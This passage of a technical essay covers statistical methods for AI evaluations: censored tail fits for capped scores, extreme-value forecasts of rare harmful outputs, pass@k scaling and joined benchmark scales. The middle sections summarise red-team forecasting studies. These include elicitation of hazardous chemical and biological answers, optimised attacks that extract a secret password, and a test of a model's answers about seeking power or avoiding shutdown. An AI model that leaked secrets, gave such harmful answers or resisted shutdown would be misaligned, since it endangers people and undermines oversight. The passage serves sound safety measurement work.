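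However, Wang chooses a separate threshold for each model, based on where an exponential fits best. In the full results, the slope for DeepSeek-V3.2 covers all errors rated 0.5 or higher, while the slope for Ministral-14B covers only those rated 2.5 or higher. Wang also publishes how often each model reached each severity level on about 4,000 of the questions, so both slopes can be recalculated using only errors rated 2.5 or higher. The slopes are then 0.93 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.12 for Ministral-14B, a gap of about one standard error. On these questions, each model made 17 errors rated 3.0 or higher. The full results suggest that DeepSeek-V3.2 has the heavier tail, but it made two errors rated 3.5 or higher and Ministral-14B made three.

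Using the same threshold for every model doesn't remove all the differences. With the language-model grades, 22 pairs of models have intervals that don't overlap at a threshold of 1.5, 38 at 2.0 and 27 at 2.5, but only 2 at 3.0. A direct comparison of how often models make errors rated 3.0 or higher found significant differences in 58 pairs with similar error rates, after correction for multiple testing. The models clearly differ in how often they make severe errors, but there is far less evidence that they differ in how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises above 3.0.

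### A scaling result that changes sign

Wang also reports that larger models have heavier severity tails. Among the 14 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the rank correlation between size and slope was −0.56. But the correlation was positive when the threshold was fixed (+0.84 at 1.5 and +0.79 at 0.5), which means larger models had lighter tails.

Wang attributes the two results to different parts of the scale. According to Wang, larger models make fewer small slips, but their remaining errors include relatively more fabrications. The published slopes don't fit this explanation well. The two smallest slopes behind the negative correlation belong to large models, Gemma-2-27B and Seed-OSS-36B. These slopes are identical to the models' slopes at a threshold of 0.5, so they cover the full range of errors, including small slips. The slope for the small Llama-3.2-3B,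 however, comes from a threshold of 3.0. Slopes on this scale are generally steeper at higher thresholds, so selecting low thresholds for some large models and high ones for small models can create a negative correlation.

The counts on the 4,000 questions also show the opposite pattern. About 12% of Llama-3.2-3B's errors were rated 3.0 or higher, compared with 1% of Seed-OSS-36B's. The negative correlation was stronger with human ratings (−0.86), which suggests that bias in the language-model graders isn't the cause, but this result doesn't resolve the question about thresholds.

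Wang also tested extrapolation by using slopes from easy questions to predict the number of errors rated 3.0 or higher on hard ones. The predictions ranked the models somewhat correctly, with a correlation of 0.44, but they were too low by a factor of more than 1.5 for 17 of the 21 models. The slopes on easy and hard questions were similar on average, but hard questions produced more errors at every severity level, which a slope can't predict.

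### What the cap does to the slope

Wang's formula for the slope is

b̂ = log₁₀e/(m̄ − m₀ + δ/2),

where m̄ is the mean of the scores at or above the threshold m₀, and δ is the step between levels, here 0.5. The δ/2 is an approximate correction for the grid, and the formula has no correction for the cap. An exact formula for an exponential tail on a grid is

b̂ = (1/δ)·log₁₀(1 + δ/(m̄ − m₀)).

Multiplying the δ inside the logarithm's brackets by the uncapped share of the exceedances accounts for the cap and gives the censored grid formula, expressed in severity points. The table shows what each formula returns in a very large sample with a threshold of 3.0, if graders record every error worse than 4.0 as 4.0.

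| True slope | Wang's formula, no cap | Wang's formula, capped | Exact grid formula, cap ignored | Censored grid formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 1.20 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.24 | 1.20 |

With a true slope of 0.90, Wang's formula gives almost the right answer, but only because two errors cancel. The approximate grid correction lowers the estimated slope, and the cap raises it. The estimate is too high for the heavier tail in the first row, where the cap has the larger effect, and too low for the lighter tail in the last row, where the grid correction does. The formula therefore shrinks the gap in slope between the heaviest and lightest tails from 0.60 to 0.38.

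In the published counts, Llama-3.2-3B made 206 errors rated 3.0 or higher, including 52 at 3.5 or higher and 16 at the maximum of 4.0. Wang's formula gives the published slope of 1.05. The exact grid formula gives 1.21, and its censored version, which corrects for the cap, gives 1.16 with a standard error of 0.09. Replacing Wang's approximate grid correction with the exact one changes the slope by 0.16, while correcting for the cap changes it by 0.05. Llama-3.2-3B also has the largest share of capped errors among the 21 models. That share is only 8% of its errors rated 3.0 or higher, so the cap matters less in these data than the grid and the choice of threshold.

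The grades are another source of error. The graders used half-point levels less often than whole ones, so the slope jumps as the threshold moves from one level to the next. When Wang merged the nine levels into seven, the new ranking of models had a correlation of only 0.43 with the original. With five levels, the correlation was 0.16. In a pilot with 100 answers, the language-model graders rated nine at 3.0 or higher, and a human expert agreed about two of them.

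## Do extreme-value forecasts of model behaviour match later samples?

An evaluator can fit a tail to the results of 1,000 queries, predict the worst result in the next 100,000, and then run those queries to check the prediction. Several groups have tried this with language models, forecasting how likely a model is to misbehave or succeed. A larger sample can measure that probability on the same scale as the forecast.

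### The riskiest of many queries

A language model's answers vary from run to run, so it may refuse a query 999 times and comply on the next attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a query produces an unwanted behaviour the query's *elicitation probability*, p. Even if no query in an evaluation causes a failure, these probabilities show which queries came closest to causing one.

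Most of the probabilities are tiny and none can exceed 1, so Jones and colleagues replace each with a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which has no upper or lower limit. They assume that the scores have an exponential-like upper tail (shape 0). The logarithm of the share of queries above a given score then falls along a straight line, which they fit to the ten highest scores and extend.

The method assumes that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. In base 10, −log p has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. One query in 10,000 should then reach about 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 about 10^(−1.8), or 1.7%. Under this assumption, 1/(−log p) has a Pareto tail, with an index of 0.18 in the example. The method is therefore closely related to the Pareto estimator,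 but it fits a line instead of averaging the log excesses.

The main test used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and Jones and colleagues computed the probability p that each of four Claude models would give one particular harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, which is 10 to 900 times as many. For comparison, they fitted a lognormal distribution to all the values of −log p. The table gives the average absolute error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

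| Evaluation queries | Method | 10,000 new queries | 50,000 | 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Extended line | 2.15 | 2.20 | 1.33 |
| 100 | Lognormal | 2.10 | 2.25 | 2.77 |
| 1,000 | Extended line | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.21 |
| 1,000 | Lognormal | 2.03 | 2.26 | 2.51 |

Across all sizes, the average error was 1.67 orders of magnitude for the line (a factor of about 47) and 2.37 for the lognormal (a factor of about 235). With 100 evaluation queries, the line did little or no better than the lognormal at the smaller sizes, probably because the top ten scores are then a tenth of the sample, which is hardly an extreme tail. Errors were lower for 90,000 queries, but this may be chance because those results use at most one split of the data per substance and model.

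The forecasts varied widely in accuracy. Jones and colleagues report that the line came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average error of 1.67 powers of ten, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 powers of ten on average. The line was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the lognormal.

The probability of one fixed answer is only a proxy for the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted those that contained the key information. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries had an average error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for reusing the highest probability from the evaluation.

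The errors are this small partly because probabilities cannot exceed 1. If the true value is 0.999 and the forecast is 0.9, the error is only 0.05, although the scores ψ are 6.9 and 2.3. This limit also keeps errors small in a test where Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown under different system prompts. The line's average error in that test was 0.06 overall, but 0.19 when no evaluation prompt had a probability above 0.5 and there was still something to forecast.

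### Why a straight line misses

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the same forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat dataset. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model's response would begin with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

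Some error is unavoidable because the highest of many scores is random. In the example where one query in 100,000 reaches 1.7%, the highest probability among 100,000 queries would fall between 0.7% and 9% in nine out of ten deployments, even if the line were exactly right.

Fitting the line to ten scores also tends to make the forecast too high. On an exponential tail, the highest and tenth-highest scores are 2.83 scale units apart on average, but the fit uses a gap of 2.30, so the forecast scores rise too steeply. This may explain why the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were more often too high than too low.

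Two other errors depend on the model. The true values curve above the line if the tail of the scores is heavier than exponential, and below it if the tail is lighter. The error can be much larger when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the evaluation missed. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a model that complies with one harmful prompt in 100 million. A million evaluation prompts would probably include none of these, while ten billion deployment prompts would include about a hundred. The evaluation scores then come only from ordinary prompts, so no method of extending their tail can account for the rare ones.

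Two experiments test forecasts made from samples that usually miss rare, harmful inputs. In the first, a language model has to keep a password secret. Only 3 of the 935 prompts for each password are attacks optimised against the model, so about 87% of random evaluation sets of 44 prompts contain none of them, while the other 891 prompts almost always include at least one. In the second, an agent crosses a grid, and about 0.15% of the layouts are full of traps. Each forecast there used 96 layouts to predict results for 1,920. Both experiments therefore made forecasts for samples about 20 times larger than the evaluation set. On WildChat, forecasts used 250 prompts to predict results for 2,050, about 8 times as many. For one WildChat set, chosen for its large error, the forecast was typically off by a factor of about 30.

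Schwarzer and Niekum then retrained the models to make the forecasts more accurate. On held-out data, the squared error fell by factors of about 60 for the passwords, 14 for the grids and 3.2 for WildChat, which means the typical error shrank by factors of about 8, 4 and 1.8.

Much of the largest improvement may come from squeezing the scores into a narrower range, which shrinks every error without making the tail straighter. In a harder version of the password game, the main training method cut the squared error by a factor of 185, but after adjustment for the narrower spread, the error was five times larger than before training. With a gentler method, the adjustment reduced the improvement only from a factor of 4.4 to 3.5 in the password game and left it at 3.2 on WildChat.

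The ceiling at 1 affected these results too. In the first run with an 8-billion-parameter model, training reduced the squared error by a factor of only 1.44, partly because the error was already small. That model leaked the password almost every time on many prompts, and a maximum is easy to forecast when the evaluation has already nearly reached it.

### Measuring the risk of each query

When harmful answers are rare, estimating a query's probability of producing one by repeated sampling takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number needed with *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, so an answer that the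 alteration makes ten times as likely counts as a tenth.

One test used 313 harmful requests and five open models. Estimates from 1,000 weighted samples generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. The comparison left out requests for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it can't confirm the method's estimates of probabilities far below one in 10,000.

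To forecast the risk of unseen queries, Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. They used 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases for evaluation and predicted the worst case in the remaining 70%. If F(t) is the share of evaluation queries with a harm probability of t or less, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds t is

1 − F(t)ⁿ.

The predictions matched the held-out queries closely in a plot, though Angell and colleagues give no average error.

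This is a much easier test than the one Jones and colleagues ran. The deployment set was only 2.3 times the size of the evaluation set, and the formula uses the observed shares directly, without fitting a tail. If one evaluation query exceeds t, the formula gives a 90% chance that at least one of the roughly 5,400 deployment queries does. It gives zero for any t above the highest evaluation value. Splitting the paraphrases at random also put versions of nearly every request in both sets, so the test included few new kinds of query.

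Even so, an evaluation that tests only one wording of a request can easily miss a risk. For Phi-4, one of the five models, one request had an estimated harm probability of 5 × 10⁻¹², while the most harmful of its 25 rewordings had a probability of 0.0015.

### Success after many attempts

The same reasoning applies to capabilities. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. But the average of this chance over a benchmark's problems often falls only as a power of k. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) trace this slower decline to the problems that the model almost never solves.

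They prove that if the density of p across problems is close to C·p^(b−1) near zero, the average failure rate after many attempts is approximately

C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant for given b. Under mild conditions the converse also holds. With b = 0.5, a hundred times as many attempts cuts the failure rate to a tenth. Each problem's own failure rate still falls exponentially, but as attempts accumulate, the remaining failures come from ever harder problems.

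This result implies that difficulty, measured as the average number of attempts needed for a success, has a Pareto tail with index 1/b. That average is 1/p, which exceeds x when p is below 1/x, and the probability of this is proportional to x^(−b). Measuring difficulty in attempts also gives the scale a natural unit and a true zero.

With n attempts per problem, the evaluator usually can't tell a success rate well below 1/n from zero, so the number of attempts needed for a success is right-censored at around n. The cutoff isn't sharp, as is also true for perfect scores on a benchmark with many items. Schaeffer and colleagues handle the unresolved problems much as a censored likelihood would. They count how many fall below 1/n and fit a distribution that puts the same share there, without assigning each problem a value.

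On simulated data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth of the error from fitting a straight line to the logarithms of failure and attempts. On real data, Schaeffer and colleagues compared the two estimates only using all the samples, and the estimates largely agreed. They didn't forecast success beyond the number of attempts already made.

In a follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found that the earlier method put too much weight on very low success rates. They instead assumed that the success rate p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1, and fitted it directly to the counts of successes. Using between 1 and 100 attempts per problem, they forecast success at up to about 1,000 attempts and compared the results with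 10,000 withheld samples per problem. Their forecasts were closer to the truth than those of earlier methods.

The choice of distribution still matters a great deal. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n attempts per problem determine the average success rate for up to n attempts, but generally not beyond, no matter how many problems are added. For example, they construct two sets of success rates that produce identical results at 64 attempts per problem. As the number of attempts k grows, the failure rate eventually falls exponentially in one set and as 1/(k + 1) in the other.

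Singh and Singh used published data with 10,000 attempts per problem to test how precisely 16 attempts would determine the failure rate at 1,000 attempts. That rate was uncertain by a factor of 1.5 to more than 2,600, depending on the model and benchmark. With 64 attempts, the uncertainty on the mathematics problems with the widest ranges shrank to about 3%.

A beta distribution like the one Kazdan and colleagues used gave forecasts 4.5% to 29% too high in three of the four cases. In the fourth, a set of 127 school mathematics problems, it underestimated the remaining failure rate by a factor of at least 85. The model solved 126 of the problems more than 20% of the time and the last one 13 times in 10,000. A smooth curve fitted mainly to easy problems assigns almost no probability to a single very hard one.

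### More cases and a longer scale

All these forecasts extrapolate to more queries or more attempts, which is a different task from extrapolating past a maximum score. Suppose 12 of 1,000 outputs receive the top score of 10 on a harm scale. An evaluator can predict that about 1,200 of the next 100,000 outputs will also score 10, and can check this by sampling them. But the new sample can't be used to check a prediction that the worst of them would have scored 60 on a longer scale, because every score is still capped at 10.

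In the query studies, a query with p = 1 produces the behaviour every time. No higher probability is possible, so the maximum of 1 isn't this kind of ceiling. The limit on attempts does leave part of the tail unobserved, but an evaluator can sample more, which is how Kazdan and colleagues could check their forecasts.

These tests hardly covered severity. Angell and colleagues, for instance, used a judge that graded each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, and counted every grade of 0.75 or more as harmful. They forecast how often a model's answers reach that threshold.

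The studies tested forecasts on scales that continued past the observed values, using new cases from the same source as the old ones. The forecasts were often wrong by a factor of ten or more when the true probabilities were small, and a rare kind of input could make the errors much larger. An extrapolation past a benchmark's maximum score can go wrong in the same ways, but no later sample can reveal the errors.

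The data from Jones and colleagues would allow a closer test, like the one that put an artificial cap on the Norwegian fire claims. An analyst could cap the probabilities at 1% and fit the tail to 1/(−log p). None of these studies capped its own data in this way.

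## What should an evaluator do when many scores are at the ceiling?

An evaluator with many scores at the ceiling can fit a tail model that treats those scores as censored, or collect new evidence that isn't capped. Fitting the model takes little work because the scores already exist, but the evaluator needs a check that could show the fit is wrong. One such check is to cap the data again at a lower level, refit the model, and compare its predictions with the known scores between the two ceilings.

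### A procedure for the censored fit

1. Choose a scale with meaningful ratios, such as dollars lost, hours of work or machines broken into. If the zero is arbitrary, use the GPD and accept its much wider intervals, or report only the share of scores at the ceiling.
2. Find the highest score that the scale records reliably, which may be below the official maximum, and treat every score from that point up as "at least M".
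3. Pick a threshold u and count the uncapped exceedances, r. With fewer than 25, the standard error of the Pareto index is more than a fifth of the index itself.
4. Fit the censored Pareto and at least two rivals, such as a lognormal and an exponential, to the same exceedances, with a censored likelihood for each.
5. Repeat the fits over a range of thresholds chosen in advance, and give r and the capped share beside each estimate.
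6. Lower the ceiling artificially, refit, and compare the predictions with the scores that the lower ceiling hid.
7. Report any level above M together with the tail model that produced it, the answers from the rival models, and the bounds that hold without a model.

To compare rival tail models, Bladt and Øhlenschlæger score each one on how well it predicts the ratios of the exceedances to the threshold, then average the scores over a range of thresholds in which the ranking is stable. Their method assumes uncapped data, but a logarithmic score extends to capped values in the same way as the likelihood. When they split a set of car injury claims by policyholder characteristics in two ways, one of the splits changed the ranking. An evaluator should therefore repeat the fit for different kinds of prompt or task.

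### A check that passes and one that fails

Suppose an agent runs a simulated business with $80,000 in its account, and the evaluator records its losses in 8,000 runs. In 400 of them, the agent loses more than $10,000, which is the threshold. The latent value is what the agent would have lost from a larger account.

The evaluator now pretends that the account held only $20,000. This caps 100 of the 400 runs and leaves 300 uncapped. The log excesses sum to 150, so the censored estimate is 150/300 = 0.50. If the power law continues, a quarter of the 100 capped runs (25) should lose more than $40,000, and a sixteenth (about 6) should lose the full $80,000. Allowing for chance and for error in the estimate, a 95% range for the count above $40,000 is 16 to 34.

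Suppose the real counts are 24 and 6. The Pareto fit passes, and refitting with the real ceiling gives 0.50 again. An exponential matched to the same runs predicts 6 losses above $40,000 and none of $80,000, so it fails badly. A lognormal predicts 18 and 2, which is a poorer match than the Pareto but not bad enough to rule it out. The evaluator could then report:

- If the power law continues past $80,000, one in 1,000 of the losses above $10,000 exceeds about $316,000, with a 95% interval of $225,000 to $444,000.
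- The lognormal puts that level at about $136,000.
- Without a tail model, the level is at least $80,000.

In the case that fails the check, the 300 smaller losses are the same, but 50 runs lose more than $40,000, including 25 that lose everything. The predictions were 25 and 6. An evaluator who skipped the check and fitted all 400 runs with the real ceiling would get an index of 225/375 = 0.60, with a reassuringly small standard error of 0.03. But the tail has an index of 0.5 up to $20,000 and 1 above it, so 0.60 is wrong for both parts. An index of 0.60 puts the one-in-1,000 loss at $631,000, whereas it would be $5 million if the index stays at 1.

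Raising the threshold to $20,000 fixes the fit. With an artificial ceiling of $40,000, the estimate is 1.0, and it correctly predicts that half of the 50 hidden runs lose everything. However, only 75 uncapped runs remain above the threshold, and the interval for the one-in-1,000 level is about $1.4 million to $18 million.

The check needs plenty of data. With 40 exceedances instead of 400, the same failure would appear as five losses above $40,000 instead of the predicted two or three, and that difference could easily be chance. Passing the check also gives no information about losses beyond the real ceiling. In the American earnings data, this check would probably have led economists to lower estimates that were already too low.

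### How much data the fit needs

If 50 models take a benchmark and the top tenth are the exceedances, the evaluator has only five scores to fit. With γ = 0.5, the standard error is 0.22 if none of the five is capped and 0.29 if two are. The exact 95% interval around an uncapped estimate of 0.5 is lopsided, from 0.24 to 1.54, so the level that one model in 1,000 exceeds could be anywhere from 3 to 1,200 times the threshold. Five scores are also too few to usefully test the fit by imposing an artificial ceiling.

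Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 100 uncapped exceedances. If a quarter of the exceedances are capped and the threshold is again set at the top tenth of scores, this requires about 1,330 models. Some leaderboards are that large, but many of their entries are variants of the same few base models. Collecting 1,330 outputs from one model is far easier, so the censored fit is better suited to outputs, runs and incidents than to comparisons across models.

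### Joining benchmarks on one scale

To find out how far apart two strong models are, an evaluator can use a harder benchmark, provided its scores can be placed on the same scale as the old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

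1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% where capability equals difficulty. They choose the values that minimise the squared errors across all the scores, with a small penalty on large values. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so they fix them by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On the resulting scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

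Ho and colleagues also tried a *clipped-linear* model, in which the expected score is a(C − D), cut off at 0 and 1. It fits about as well, explaining 86.8% of the variance compared with 86.4% for the S-curve. In this version the ceiling has an exact position on the capability scale, C = D + 1/a. Every capability above that point predicts a score of 100%, so a perfect score shows only that the model is at or above it. This is right-censoring, with a different ceiling for each benchmark. (A full censored likelihood would also allow for noise, which can lift a model just below the ceiling to a perfect score.)

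Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty D = 0 and a harder one has D = 1.5, both with a slope of 0.5. The easy one reaches its ceiling at a capability of 2, and the harder one at 3.5. If a model scores 100% on the easy benchmark and 40% on the harder one, the first score implies a capability of at least 2, and the second implies 2.3. But the evaluator can place the harder benchmark on the same scale as the easy one only by using models with capabilities between 1.5 and 2, which score above zero on the harder benchmark and below 100% on the easy one. Without such models, the scores don't determine how much harder the second benchmark is.

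Epoch AI maintains a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index now uses a Bayesian fit in which each score follows a beta distribution around the S-curve. That distribution can't produce a score of exactly 1, so Epoch AI changes perfect scores to 0.999, and the fit treats them as exact values instead of censored ones.

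This matters for very capable models. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21 on this scale. With a noise level of 0.1, near the centre of Epoch AI's prior, a perfect score fits an index of about 167 best and fits 187 about 25 times worse. But a more capable model is more likely to get everything right, and under a censored likelihood the probability of a perfect score would rise from 0.39 at 167 to 0.99 at 187. The effect on published values is probably small, because a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, and scores in that range provide most of the information.

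*A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates the difference with a simplified version of the index. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, determines a model's index to within about 0.75 points. That margin grows to 4 points at a score of 95% and 19 points at 99%. These figures are based on the assumption of equal noise at every score, which overstates the error near the top.

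A joined scale also assumes that one number describes each model. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index, 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, 164 to 167. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single number with four skills, which predicts held-out scores much better. But only 6% of the possible scores exist, and repeated fits produced different skills until the statistical model included assumptions about the order of human groups and of successive releases. The post also suggests giving each benchmark its own ceiling, so that a plateau caused by saturation isn't mistaken for extreme difficulty.

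The choice of linking benchmarks matters too. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which uses a similar scale to adjust AI prices for quality, first fits ten anchor benchmarks that connect older and newer models, and excludes any benchmark that no longer separates recent models. Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates the difficulty of very new benchmarks, because most models still score close to zero on them.

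If the strongest models get middling scores on some benchmark, a joined scale is better than the censored fit for comparing them, because it replaces extrapolation with data. The joined scale doesn't estimate the tail of a single model's outputs. The index also has no meaningful Pareto tail, because its zero is arbitrary. However, Epoch AI found at the index's launch that 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, so an evaluator could convert the index to hours. If models' excess over some high index level were exponential with a mean of 5 points, their time horizons would have a Pareto tail with γ = log 2, or 0.69.

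### High quantiles below the ceiling

A ceiling doesn't change a quantile that lies below it, so an evaluator can estimate the 98th percentile without a tail model if fewer than 2% of scores are at the ceiling.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, use the 98th percentile of scores to describe the performance developers can attain with a given amount of pre-training compute. They collected scores for thousands of open models on six benchmarks and fitted an S-curve to the 98th percentile as a function of the logarithm of compute. Their loss function penalizes a score above the curve 49 times as much as one equally far below it, which pushes the curve up until about 2% of scores lie above it. At 10²⁴ training operations, the fitted 98th percentile is 83% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, and 54% on a set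 of hard mathematics problems.

To test the curves, Zhang and colleagues fitted them to one period's models and counted how many of the next period's scores fell below them. For four of the six benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. That margin is large, because only 2% of scores should lie above the curve, so an error of two points means that either none do or 4% do. In mathematics, more than the intended 2% of later models beat the curve, so attainable accuracy was rising at a fixed level of compute.

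The method assumes that the models in the sample represent what developers can do, and that training methods change slowly. It works better than the censored fit for estimating the score developers can reach with a given budget, when that score is well below the maximum. It can't describe the top 1 in 1,000 models or scores above M.

### Expert judgement about the tail

A statistician can also build expert judgement, such as claims experts' estimates for open insurance claims, into the tail fit itself. Bladt, Albrecher and Beirlant (2019), in *Combined Tail Estimation Using Censored Data and Expert Information*, add a penalty to the censored likelihood for each capped observation. The penalty grows as the fitted index moves away from the one the expert proposes. With their recommended penalty strength, the result is a weighted average:

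γ̂ = (uncapped share × censored estimate) + (capped share × expert's index).

The combined estimate in effect adds the expert's index γ to each capped log excess, to replace the part hidden by the ceiling, and then averages over all the exceedances. Setting the expert's γ to zero is equivalent to treating capped scores as exact.

In the earlier example, 50 of the 200 exceedances are capped at 2u, and the censored estimate is 0.50. If an expert proposes an index of 0.8, the combined index is 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.575, and the one-in-1,000 level rises from 32u to 53u. With several experts, the formula uses the average of their indices.

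Bladt and colleagues prove that if the expert is exactly right, the combined estimate has a smaller error in large samples than the censored one. But the expert's weight is the capped share, which doesn't shrink as the sample grows. If the true index in the example is 0.50, the expert's error of 0.3 shifts the estimate by 0.075 whether there are 200 exceedances or 200,000. The penalty is equivalent to a Bayesian prior that gets stronger as the number of capped scores increases.

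The formula also assumes the same index below and above the ceiling. If the expert means that the tail becomes heavier above M, the evaluator should keep the observed scores below 2u and apply the expert's index only above 2u, instead of averaging. This puts the one-in-1,000 level at 166u.

Expert judgement works better than the plain censored fit when many scores are capped and the experts can examine the capped cases. In the business simulation, experts could read the transcripts of the runs that emptied the account and estimate how much more the agent would have spent. An expert who only believes that tails are generally heavy adds no evidence about those runs.

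### Restoring the variation

If the evaluator can still run the models, adding harder items is usually the best remedy. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes an automatic way to build them, which combines a simple request with a few added skills that make it harder, then keeps the combinations that the target model passes about half the time. The information that one trial gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of passing, so one trial at 50% gives about as much information as 25 trials at 99%.

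Because every model gets items near its own limit, the raw pass rates are all close to half and can't be used to compare models. Comparing them requires a common difficulty scale, which assumes that items have roughly the same order of difficulty for every model. When that assumption holds, harder items work better than the censored fit because they measure ability above the old ceiling.

Cost and time per success can separate models without new items, as they did for the two Astra models on AISI's hardest range. A successful run has an exact duration, and a run that reaches the time limit is right-censored, so the evaluator can apply the same likelihood to durations. This approach assumes that differences in time and cost reflect ability rather than faster hardware or a price cut. It is better than a censored fit for comparing efficiency on a task all the models can do, but it doesn't measure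 their ability on harder tasks.

Transcripts of solved tasks can also provide evidence of capability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests this on past data, counting an item as saturated if the three best models of the previous half-year all solved it. Language-model judges compared pairs of correct solutions to these items, and the paper used their verdicts to predict each new model's capability on harder items. The mean squared error over 16 models was 0.26. A baseline that gave every new model the previous group's average had an error of 1.37, but it is easy to beat because it ignores progress.

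The method assumes that new models show their ability in the same ways as old ones. It failed for the first reasoning models in early 2025, when the judges underestimated five models' mathematical capability by 2.1 to 3.0 units and the mean squared error rose to 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three models of the older kind in the same period.
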